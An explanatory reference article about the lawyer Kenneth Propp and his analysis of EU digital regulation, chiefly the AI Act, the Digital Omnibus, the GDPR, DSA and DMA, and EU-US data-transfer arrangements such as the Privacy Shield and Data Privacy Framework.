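# Kenneth Propp on the EU AI Act and transatlantic digital regulation

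## Who is Kenneth Propp, and which EU laws does he write about?

Kenneth Propp is an American lawyer who explains European Union (EU) digital law to US readers and assesses what it means for US-EU relations. He was a career lawyer at the US State Department and spent four years at the US mission to the EU in Brussels. He now writes mainly for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank; Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security; and the Cross-Border Data Forum, a group that studies government access to data held abroad. He covers the EU's rules on personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence, the agreements under which data crosses the Atlantic, and Europe's attempts to depend less on American technology.

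His June 2026 article on cloud computing, *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, is fairly typical. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a law that would set levels of independence from foreign control for suppliers of sensitive public cloud services. Propp (2026) went through the draft's main articles and annex, identified the US laws that would cause problems for American suppliers, and considered how the US government might respond.

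### Career and outside interests

Propp was a senior attorney in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser. According to Georgetown Law, he specialised there in international criminal law and in trade and investment law, and he also served as legal adviser to the US embassy in Germany. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits him with negotiating several US–EU data-transfer agreements, which covered mutual legal assistance (prosecutors in one country asking another country for evidence), passenger name records (the booking details that airlines pass to border authorities) and financial transaction data.

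From 2011 to 2015 Propp was legal counselor at the US mission in Brussels, where he led American engagement with the EU on privacy and digital law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012 and negotiators settled the text in December 2015, so his posting covered nearly the whole negotiation. He also worked on the talks that led to the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement for sending personal data to US companies. The EU's highest court struck it down in 2020.

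Propp then moved to industry, working from 2016 to 2018 as director of trade policy at BSA | The Software Alliance, an association of major software companies. Since then he has combined think-tank work with teaching. Lawfare's *Kenneth Propp* page and his June 2026 article list three current posts: senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's Europe Center, senior fellow at the Cross-Border Data Forum, and adjunct professor of EU law at Georgetown. Georgetown Law also calls him a contributing editor of Lawfare, and the Progressive Policy Institute's *Kenneth Propp* page lists him as a senior fellow there, but these two titles may be out of date.

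He also advises companies on transatlantic digital policy. Lawfare discloses this under his articles, Georgetown Law specifies that he consults for technology companies, and the Atlantic Council's *Kenneth Propp* page uses the stronger phrase "advises and advocates". None of the three names a client, so readers cannot tell whether a given article concerns a client's business.

That should probably count most where Propp judges whether an EU rule is fair to American firms or too heavy for them, since technology companies lobby on those questions. It should count less where he sets out what a law requires, because anyone can compare his account with the text. In the cloud article, Propp points out that Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can themselves compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad, an argument US cloud providers would welcome. But he also makes two points that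 an industry brief would have handled differently. He calls those providers' position in Europe "oligopolistic", and he reports the Commission's estimate that about 70 percent of public contracts would fall under the lowest level of the scheme, where the European subsidiaries of US companies would appear to meet most of the requirements already.

Propp also has an interest in his own past work, because he sometimes assesses arrangements that he helped to negotiate or design. In 2022 he, the French law professor Théodore Christakis and the American law professor Peter Swire argued that the US government could create an independent body to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance without a new act of Congress. The government did so that October. When a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 led critics to say that the body had lost its independence, the three defended it in *No, Trump v. Slaughter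 does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. They are not neutral observers of that mechanism, though they are open about the history and their argument should be judged on its legal merits either way.

### How the EU makes and enforces a law

In nearly all fields, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each decides what amendments it wants, and then their negotiators work out a common text with the Commission's participation. The text becomes law only if both Parliament and the Council approve it. Council approval usually takes 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so no single government can block a digital law.

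An EU law can be a directive, which each member country must write into its own law, or a regulation, which applies directly everywhere in the EU. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act (the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence) are all regulations, even though three of them are called acts.

EU laws take years to make, and drafts change a good deal along the way. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the final text dates from 2024, and many of its duties start later still. Propp often publishes within weeks of a proposal, so these articles are useful early guides, but they describe a draft. Parliament and Council can still rewrite the proposed cloud law he analysed in June 2026.

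Enforcement varies from law to law. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and when a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base takes the lead. For many of the largest American technology companies, that is the Irish authority. The Commission alone enforces the Digital Markets Act. It shares enforcement of the Digital Services Act with national regulators and handles the largest platforms itself. Enforcement of the AI Act is also divided between the national and EU levels. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines before the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, before the Court of Justice. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported that in September 2026 experts called for a single European digital agency to close what they saw as an enforcement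 gap.

### The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. It lets organisations use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent or the performance of a contract, and it gives people rights to see their data, correct it and in some cases have it erased. It covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and it restricts sending personal data outside the EU unless the data stays adequately protected. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The transfer rules are a particular problem for American firms that run global services from US data centres. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for the way it sent Facebook users' data to the United States.

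The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services deal with illegal content. Platforms must give users a way to report it, explain their decisions to remove posts, and let users contest those decisions. Other laws, mostly national ones, determine what is illegal. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, submit to outside audits, and keep a public archive of the advertisements they carry. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

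The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition between businesses. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose size and position let them control how other businesses reach customers online. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals, may not combine personal data from its different services without consent, and must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers outside its app store. The DMA sets these rules in advance, while ordinary competition law works case by case, after the harm, through investigations that can last for years. Fines go up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

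None of the three laws singles out companies by nationality. But Burwell and Propp (2026) observe in *Digital sovereignty* that American companies provide the overwhelming majority of digital services in the EU, so the laws fall mostly on them. Frances Burwell, Propp's co-author on this subject, is also at the Atlantic Council. According to their report, three US companies supplied 65 percent of the EU's cloud market in 2021, while all providers with headquarters in the EU supplied less than 16 percent. Size thresholds add to this effect. When the Commission named its first six gatekeepers in September 2023, five were American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and the other was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

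In April 2025, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The Commission also fined Google €2.95 billion that year over advertising technology, but under the EU's older competition rules. People often group that fine with the others in political arguments.

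It is harder to tell whether European lawmakers wanted this outcome. Burwell and Propp note that some openly did, among them Andreas Schwab, the member of the European Parliament who led its work on the DMA and who wanted to counter the dominance of US firms. Other Europeans saw the laws as a better model for the internet, regardless of who ran the platforms. The fines do not settle the question, because a neutral rule for very large platforms would also have hit American companies first. The DSA investigations are slightly better evidence, and they suggest that the purpose was not purely anti-American. By early 2026 they also covered the Chinese firms AliExpress, Temu and TikTok and several pornography platforms based in Europe.

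### Main publications, 2020–2026

Propp publishes a lot, often with co-authors. The best starting point for a newcomer is probably his January 2026 report with Burwell, which covers most of his themes and gives the political background. It is their third report on digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology and more able to govern its own digital market, after those of June 2020 and November 2022. Propp continues the subject in his June 2026 article on the cloud proposal, which he wrote alone.

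He has written fewer articles on AI, the main ones with Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown. They responded to the Commission's first plans for AI rules in March 2020 and to the proposed AI Act in April 2021. In December 2025 they wrote in Lawfare about the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws. The summary on the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Posts by Kenneth Propp* page describes the proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act as modest but a dramatic change of direction.

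Propp writes most often about personal data and the conditions for sending it to the United States. Two papers for the Progressive Policy Institute, one on data transfers and one on digital trade, came out in the summer of 2020, just before the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield. Swire and Propp published an analysis of the judgment the next day, 17 July 2020. On 13 August they proposed a way to meet the court's objection that Europeans had no proper redress against US surveillance, in an article that won an award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. Propp alone wrote a January 2021 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Transatlantic Data Transfers: The Slow-Motion Crisis*. Christakis joined Swire and Propp for a December 2021 article on common principles for government access to data, which the Atlantic Council lists among Propp's work, and for the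 2022 articles on redress. The three were still writing about the redress mechanism in 2026, and on 1 October the Cross-Border Data Forum posted their piece on the Supreme Court ruling.

Police and border cooperation is the field closest to his State Department work. Christakis and Propp examined the UK–US agreement on direct access to electronic evidence in April 2020, and Propp alone wrote about a possible EU–US equivalent in January 2021. On 25 March 2026 the Atlantic Council published his brief on the American request for access to European biometric data, such as fingerprints. Propp, Richard Salgado and Mona Giacometti published a guide to the EU's new rules on electronic evidence on 29 June 2026. Propp's *The Unexpected Emergence of the EU as a U.S. Counterterrorism Partner*, published on 11 September 2026, discusses the years after the 2001 attacks, when the United States and the EU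 began building the information-sharing arrangements that he later helped to negotiate.

He has also written, more briefly, about the dispute over online speech. In an August 2025 article for the Atlantic Council, he explained why the US–EU quarrel over content rules was likely to get worse. He later wrote in Lawfare about US visa bans on Europeans involved in content moderation and said he expected the EU to respond, according to the summary in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Article Archive*.

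## What does Propp think of the EU AI Act?

Propp broadly supports the AI Act. He and Mark MacCarthy assessed it for Lawfare in 2020, 2021 and 2025, and consistently liked its basic design, which puts few duties on most AI and requires checks on riskier uses before they reach the market. They criticised the draft law mostly for protecting people too little. One would not expect this from an adviser to technology companies, which makes the criticism easier to trust.

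### The White Paper of 2020

In February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper, a document that outlines possible legislation and invites comments. High-risk AI systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment, a check of compliance before sale or use. A system would usually count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant harm. Hospital scheduling software, for instance, would usually not count because it rarely endangers anyone. A few uses, including recruitment and facial recognition, would count in any sector.

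MacCarthy and Propp (2020), in *The EU’s White Paper on AI*, called the plan "sensible and thoughtful". They wrote that it was more selective than the GDPR, though Americans might caricature it as another case of Brussels regulating first. They also thought advance checks addressed a real problem, because organisations kept deploying automated systems without proper vetting. A system for detecting welfare fraud was already in use when a Dutch court ruled that it violated human rights, and an outside researcher found racial bias in a health care algorithm after years of use.

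MacCarthy and Propp wanted the law to apply to every high-risk automated decision, whatever the technique. The Commission seemed to have a narrower scope in mind. Its White Paper defined AI broadly but mostly discussed machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data for itself. MacCarthy and Propp's example was the scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Existing scores use regression, a much older statistical method that gives each factor a weight, and they still create a substantial risk of discrimination against African Americans.

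The Commission's 2021 draft covered traditional statistics, but the final law is narrower. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Morrison Foerster's lawyers welcomed a definition along these lines in *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* because they found the earlier ones too wide. In guidelines of February 2025, the Commission excluded some uses of linear and logistic regression from the definition, reasoning that they do little more than basic data processing. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and it is unclear whether they exclude a score whose weights come from thousands of past cases. But a company selling such a score can now argue that the Act does not apply, an argument it would not have had under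 the 2021 draft.

### The 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. A week later, MacCarthy and Propp (2021) reviewed the draft in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules* and praised its "sound risk-based structure".

It banned AI that harms people through subliminal techniques or by exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children. It also banned general social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. MacCarthy and Propp suspected that "there may be less here than meets the eye". A regulator would first have to decide that a particular system was manipulative, and they saw the social scoring ban mainly as a way for the EU to distance itself from China. Police could still use live facial recognition to look for missing children, prevent a specific terrorist attack or find suspects in serious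 crimes. The facial recognition ban also did not seem to cover searches of old photographs and video.

Propp returned to police use in December 2023, when he commented on the final deal alongside Burwell, Brookie and colleagues in *Experts react*. Many members of Parliament feared mass surveillance, while national governments wanted live recognition for events such as the Paris Olympics. Propp thought the compromise was close to the Commission's original exceptions. Under the final Act, police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority, in advance or within 48 hours.

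The tier below the bans covered two groups of high-risk systems. The first was safety components in products that EU law already regulated, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The second was a list of uses that threaten people's rights or safety, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, immigration and policing.

Most duties fell on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. Providers had to use relevant and representative data, document how the system worked, tell customers how accurate it was, and let a human overrule or stop it. MacCarthy and Propp likened these requirements to those American financial regulators already set for the models that financial companies use.

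The provider then had to carry out the conformity assessment, and repeat it if the system later changed substantially. After the sale, it had to keep collecting data on the system's performance and correct any faults. The two authors considered this monitoring an important innovation alongside the conformity assessment, since a system can pass a test and still go wrong in use.

They were less impressed by the enforcement scheme, which they called "particularly baroque". National authorities would investigate, with access to source code if needed, and could order a system off the market. An objection from another country or the Commission would start an EU-wide consultation. Fines could reach €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for banned practices and for breaking training data rules. The 2024 Act raised the top rate to 7 percent for banned practices but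 cut it to 3 percent for most other breaches, including breaches of the data rules.

### The four gaps

MacCarthy and Propp listed four "surprising" gaps in the draft and expected lawmakers to revisit them.

One problem was that people often would not know an AI system was assessing them. Under the draft, people chatting with a bot had to be told it was a machine, but a bank could use AI to score a loan applicant without telling them. Lawmakers largely fixed this. Paragraph 11 of the European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to inform people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps to make decisions about them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

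The European Commission's *Article 86* text goes further than the two authors had asked. It lets people demand a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Consumer groups had campaigned for this right, according to BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). An analysis from AlgoSoc argues that its practical value may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems.

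The final Act only partly closes the gap on bias. The preamble to the 2021 draft discussed algorithmic discrimination at length, but the binding articles contained only hints of it. Providers clearly had to measure and disclose accuracy, but it was unclear whether they had to test if a system treated women or ethnic minorities worse. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this July, confirms that the final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting such biases.

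Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. The European Commission's *Article 27* text applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants is therefore exempt. Deployers that must do the assessment have to send the results to a regulator, but Article 27 does not require them to publish the results. MacCarthy and Propp wanted published comparisons of how a system affects different groups, which the Act still does not generally require.

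Lawmakers changed very little about conformity assessments. The two authors had pointed out that for most uses on the high-risk list, the provider checked its own system and attached a mark to show that it complied, and that only facial identification needed an outside assessor. According to the amending law's preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list in which outside assessors have a role. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems check their own systems.

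MacCarthy and Propp overstated this point when they wrote that companies could withhold even their declaration of conformity, the signed statement that a system meets the rules, from the public. Article 60 of the 2021 proposal set up a public database of the systems on the high-risk list, and Annex VIII required providers to enter a copy of the declaration. The public could have read it for most of those systems, though not for AI inside toys or machinery, which the database did not cover. The error does not weaken their argument much, because a declaration only asserts that a system complies, and the technical file behind it, with the test results, goes to regulators alone.

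The fourth gap MacCarthy and Propp saw was that the draft left large technology companies "virtually unscathed". It did not treat the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping or app stores as high-risk. They guessed that this was because the Commission was already regulating the big platforms through the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Burwell and colleagues noted in 2023 that the final deal also left social media recommender systems, which choose what users see, off the high-risk list. By then, however, lawmakers had added rules that applied to several of the same companies.

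### General-purpose models

The Commission wrote its draft a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe two tiers of duties. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

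A code of practice fills in the details. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the final text to 10 July 2025 and lists chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the top tier. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, approved the code shortly afterwards, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*. Most of the leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The code is voluntary. Signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but providers can rely on it to show how they meet their duties.

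The duties took effect in August 2025, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported. Under the original timetable, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. That was only four months ago, too short a time to judge how strictly it will enforce the rules.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models probably close less of the "Big Tech" gap than they seem to. Google, Microsoft and Meta now have duties as makers of models, but MacCarthy and Propp were complaining about the algorithms that rank posts, search results and products, which a company can run without a general-purpose model. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits cover those algorithms on the largest platforms, but the AI Act still does not treat them as high-risk.

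Propp has published little on general-purpose models. His 2023 comment mentions them only in passing, as the other dispute that negotiators left to the end. The December 2025 article with MacCarthy lists chatbots among the high-risk systems. That is too broad, since a chatbot is high-risk only when it is intended for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as screening job applicants. He doesn't say in either piece whether he thinks the two-tier scheme is good.

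### Companies outside the EU

The Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. A foreign company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply. MacCarthy and Propp drew attention to a less obvious test in the 2021 draft, which remains in the final law. Under this test, the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

Suppose a firm in Ohio, with no European office, ranks job applicants using software on its own servers there. A manufacturer in Munich sends it 400 applications, gets back a ranked list and interviews the top twenty. The Act applies to the Ohio firm because the manufacturer uses the ranking in Germany. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, explains that screening applications is on the high-risk list. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to document its system, check it for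 bias and carry out a conformity assessment. The deployer will also have to tell the applicants about the software. Either company could be the deployer, depending on how they divide the work, because the Act defines a deployer as whoever uses the system "under its authority".

Now suppose the client is in Chicago and one of the applicants is a French citizen living in Lyon. The Act probably does not apply, even though the software has processed that applicant's data, because the client uses the ranking in the United States. MacCarthy and Propp wrote that the test could reach companies that process data about EU citizens, which is slightly imprecise because the test depends on where someone uses the result.

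The Brussels effect is a separate matter. It occurs when companies or governments adopt EU rules outside the EU market. One example would be if the Ohio firm also followed the EU rules for its Chicago client because running two versions cost more than running one. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, calls this the *de facto* effect. The *de jure* effect occurs when other governments use EU law as a template.

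MacCarthy and Propp have been cautious about whether companies and governments outside the EU would follow its rules. In 2020 they wrote that companies "may find it easier" to standardise on the stricter EU rules. In 2021 they predicted flatly that the United States would not copy the Act's comprehensive structure and thought cooperation would have to be narrower. They considered whether the Act came to dominate globally "far from the whole story", because other countries could learn from its concrete answers to hard questions without adopting it. Propp sounded more confident in 2023, when he called the police compromise "bound to have an impact on the US debate", though he also saw no realistic prospect of federal action on facial recognition.

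Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a draft, similarly forecast that the Act would affect many AI systems around the world but that the Brussels effect would be limited. The Ohio example suggests why. Most of the extra work is paperwork, notices and checks, and a firm can leave out much of it for clients outside the EU. The effect should be stronger where building a second version is expensive, as with a medical device or a very large model.

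### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in two parts, one amending the AI Act and the other dealing mainly with the GDPR and other data rules. In *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) attributed the change more to European worries about falling behind in AI than to American pressure. They considered the AI Act amendments "minor modifications" that left the basic protections in place.

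MacCarthy and Propp thought one of the GDPR proposals was more significant. It would let companies use personal data to develop AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", without obtaining and documenting each person's consent. That proposal is not yet law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers split off the changes to the AI Act and rushed them through before the high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The changes came into force on 27 July and differ in several ways from the proposal MacCarthy and Propp analysed.

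| Subject | Proposal, as described by MacCarthy and Propp | Law in force, from EUR-Lex |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring | Start six months after standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Start 12 months after standards are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
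| Systems on the list that the provider considers low-risk | No public registration | Registration stays, with fewer details |
| Use of sensitive data to find bias | All AI systems, where necessary | All AI systems, where strictly necessary |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Commission and governments promote it | Companies must still support it, but need not guarantee a set level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | Extension to 2 February 2027 | Extension to 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market |

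Parliament and the Council reversed or softened several of the Commission's cuts. They also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Except for the delay, "minor modifications" therefore describes the final law better than it described the proposal.

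MacCarthy and Propp observed that the delay did not change the substance of the high-risk duties. That is true, but it postponed most of the improvements lawmakers had made on the gaps the two identified in 2021. Employers and banks will not have to tell people about a high-risk system until December 2027, when the rules on bias testing and rights assessments also start to apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter, but people may find it hard to use before the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

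A provider that has lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. The 2024 Act already included this exemption, but the later dates let more systems qualify.

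The 2025 article also contains two minor errors. It describes the fundamental rights assessment as a duty on providers, when it falls on certain deployers. It also gives the delay as 16 or 24 months, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for products, because the product rules were not due to start until August 2027.

MacCarthy and Propp's main objection was that the Commission "might well be choosing the wrong policy lever". They doubted that digital rules were keeping European companies out of the AI market, and instead blamed a fragmented single market, weak capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws. They thought it would be more useful to copy America's active support for industry, such as subsidies, tax credits and priority access to energy for data centres. Their argument is plausible but not demonstrated, since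 they gave no figures for compliance costs. The amending law's preamble acknowledges a heavier burden than expected, but attributes it to late technical standards and governments that were slow to set up their authorities, neither of which would be a reason to weaken the rules themselves.

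## How far can the US and the EU agree on AI and data?

The United States and the EU have agreed on shared terms, joint research and broad principles for AI, but they do not accept each other's rules. They have gone further on personal data, with several detailed arrangements. The main obstacle there has been the EU's top court, which has struck down two arrangements for commercial data and is considering a challenge to the third.

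### Cooperation on AI

In 2021, MacCarthy and Propp predicted that the United States would not copy the EU's comprehensive AI rules, citing different regulatory philosophies and a different balance of business, consumer and civil society interests. They suggested narrower forms of cooperation. US companies could self-certify, under US government control, that they meet the EU's high-risk criteria, or each side could accept the other's conformity assessments. They also proposed joint research, and talks between regulators in fields such as finance and employment.

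Self-certification would probably have changed less than it seems to, because most providers of systems on the high-risk list, including American ones, already check their own systems. The proposal would mainly have added a US agency to supervise them. Mutual recognition would matter more for products such as medical devices, which often need an outside assessor. The final Act allows assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU, but the United States has not made one for AI.

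The outcome roughly matched the less ambitious proposals. In June 2021 the US and the EU set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior ministers and commissioners. Its AI group produced a plan in December 2022 for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, and then a glossary of 65 shared terms. The two sides also began joint research on using AI in areas such as weather forecasting and electricity grids. The council started work on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries finished in October 2023. None of this was binding. The council's sixth meeting, in April 2024, seems to have been its last.

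MacCarthy and Propp predicted that the United States would reject a single set of rules for risky uses of AI across the whole economy, and at the federal level this has held. Even a federal law on the most powerful models would not refute them. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and no bill to regulate advanced AI has become law. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado came closest to the European approach with a 2024 law that required developers and users of "high-risk" systems to guard against discrimination, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

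The AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also tests how far the two sides can agree. In negotiations, the United States wanted the treaty to cover public authorities and let each country decide whether to cover private companies, while the EU wanted it to cover both. The compromise requires each country to address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including three Council of Europe members. The United States signed under the Biden administration and has not ratified. Propp does not appear to have written about the treaty.

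### Schrems II and the problem of redress

The GDPR lets personal data flow freely to a foreign country once the Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. The Court of Justice interprets "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to protection inside the EU, and it applies that test to government surveillance as well as to companies. A dispute over commercial data therefore came to depend on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

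Under Safe Harbor, the first arrangement with the United States, companies promised to follow privacy principles, but US national security needs took priority over them. As Propp (2024) recounts in *Who's a national security risk?*, that exception became a political problem in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the NSA was collecting European data. The Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems challenged the arrangement, and the court struck it down in 2015. The judges objected that US authorities could get general access to people's communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy.

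The replacement, the Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would take up Europeans' complaints with the intelligence agencies. More than 5,300 companies had relied on the Privacy Shield by July 2020, when the court rejected it too in the case known as Schrems II. The ombudsperson belonged to the executive branch and could not give the agencies binding orders, and complainants could not appeal to a court. The judges also found the scale of US surveillance disproportionate.

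Propp and Swire (2020), in *After Schrems II*, complained that the court had used an "idealized, formal standard" that European intelligence agencies did not have to meet, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The complaint lost some of its force less than two months later, when the same court ruled in October 2020 that EU law applies to government orders requiring telecoms companies to keep or hand over data for national security. EU law still does not cover interception that agencies carry out without a company's help.

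Propp and Swire also proposed a remedy. Privacy officers inside the intelligence agencies would investigate a complaint, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which already oversees some US surveillance, would review the result. But US federal courts only hear people who can show an injury, and people under secret surveillance rarely can. Propp and Swire borrowed a solution from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a document without proving injury. The agency has a legal duty to respond properly, and a judge can check whether it did. A new statute could likewise require agencies to investigate complaints about surveillance, and a judge would review the quality of the investigation without the complainant having to prove an injury.

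President Biden's executive order of October 2022, on which the Data Privacy Framework depends, kept the two stages but changed several important details.

| Feature | Propp and Swire's proposal (2020) | Mechanism under the 2022 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Privacy officers in the agencies | Civil liberties officer under the Director of National Intelligence |
| Who reviews the result | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges have life tenure | Data Protection Review Court, a Justice Department body whose judges come from outside government and serve fixed terms |
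| How a case reaches review | Probably automatically | Complainant or intelligence agency must apply |
| Legal basis | New act of Congress | Executive order and Justice Department regulation |
| Who can complain | Europeans and Americans | People from countries the attorney general has approved |

Complainants learn only that the investigator either found no violation or has dealt with one. That gives them no basis for an appeal, so Propp and Swire leaned towards making appeals automatic.

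The change of judge matters more. In 2020 the two authors warned that the Supreme Court was making independence inside the executive branch constitutionally doubtful, and they relied on a life-tenured judge to correct any flaws in the investigation. By 2022 they and Christakis argued that a statute was unnecessary. The best precedent for that view is *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which held that a regulation protecting the Watergate prosecutor bound the government for as long as it stayed in force. The weakness of this approach is that a later administration can repeal the regulation.

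### The Data Privacy Framework in court

The Commission approved the framework on 10 July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, soon asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He sits on the board of France's data protection authority but sued in a personal capacity, as Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. In October 2024, Propp (2024) reported in *Navigating between data war and peace* that many commentators expected the case to fail for procedural reasons. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, but on its merits.

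The General Court found that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges did not undermine their independence. It also held that the safeguards should be judged by their strength, whatever type of legal text contains them. It accepted that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body, as long as judicial review is available afterwards.

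Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. According to the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he disputes all three findings and also objects that the US president can secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection. The point about the legal text probably threatens the framework most. If the Court of Justice requires a statute, only Congress can repair the redress mechanism, and Propp considered new legislation doubtful even before the 2024 election. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the court had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

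The General Court judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023, so it did not consider that President Trump later fired two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without cause. The board helps vet the review court's judges and checks how the redress process works. James (2026) criticised the firings in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

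Then, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework. Schrems's organisation noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and called for the decision to be withdrawn. Noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* adds that the review court's independence depends on an executive order that Trump can change at any time. In July, the EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission to review the framework.

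Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. The Commission's Louisa Klingvall said the ruling chiefly concerned its commercial side, not government access to data. Her distinction is correct, because the FTC has no part in complaints about surveillance, but it does not fully answer the objection, because EU law also requires independent supervision of companies. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises, and that a complaint would reach it only after the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration had all failed to settle it.

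Propp, Swire and Christakis defended the redress mechanism, which the *Slaughter* ruling affects less directly. No statute protected the review court's judges from dismissal, so the Supreme Court had no such protection to strike down. But noyb's point about the executive order would still hold if the Court had ruled the other way.

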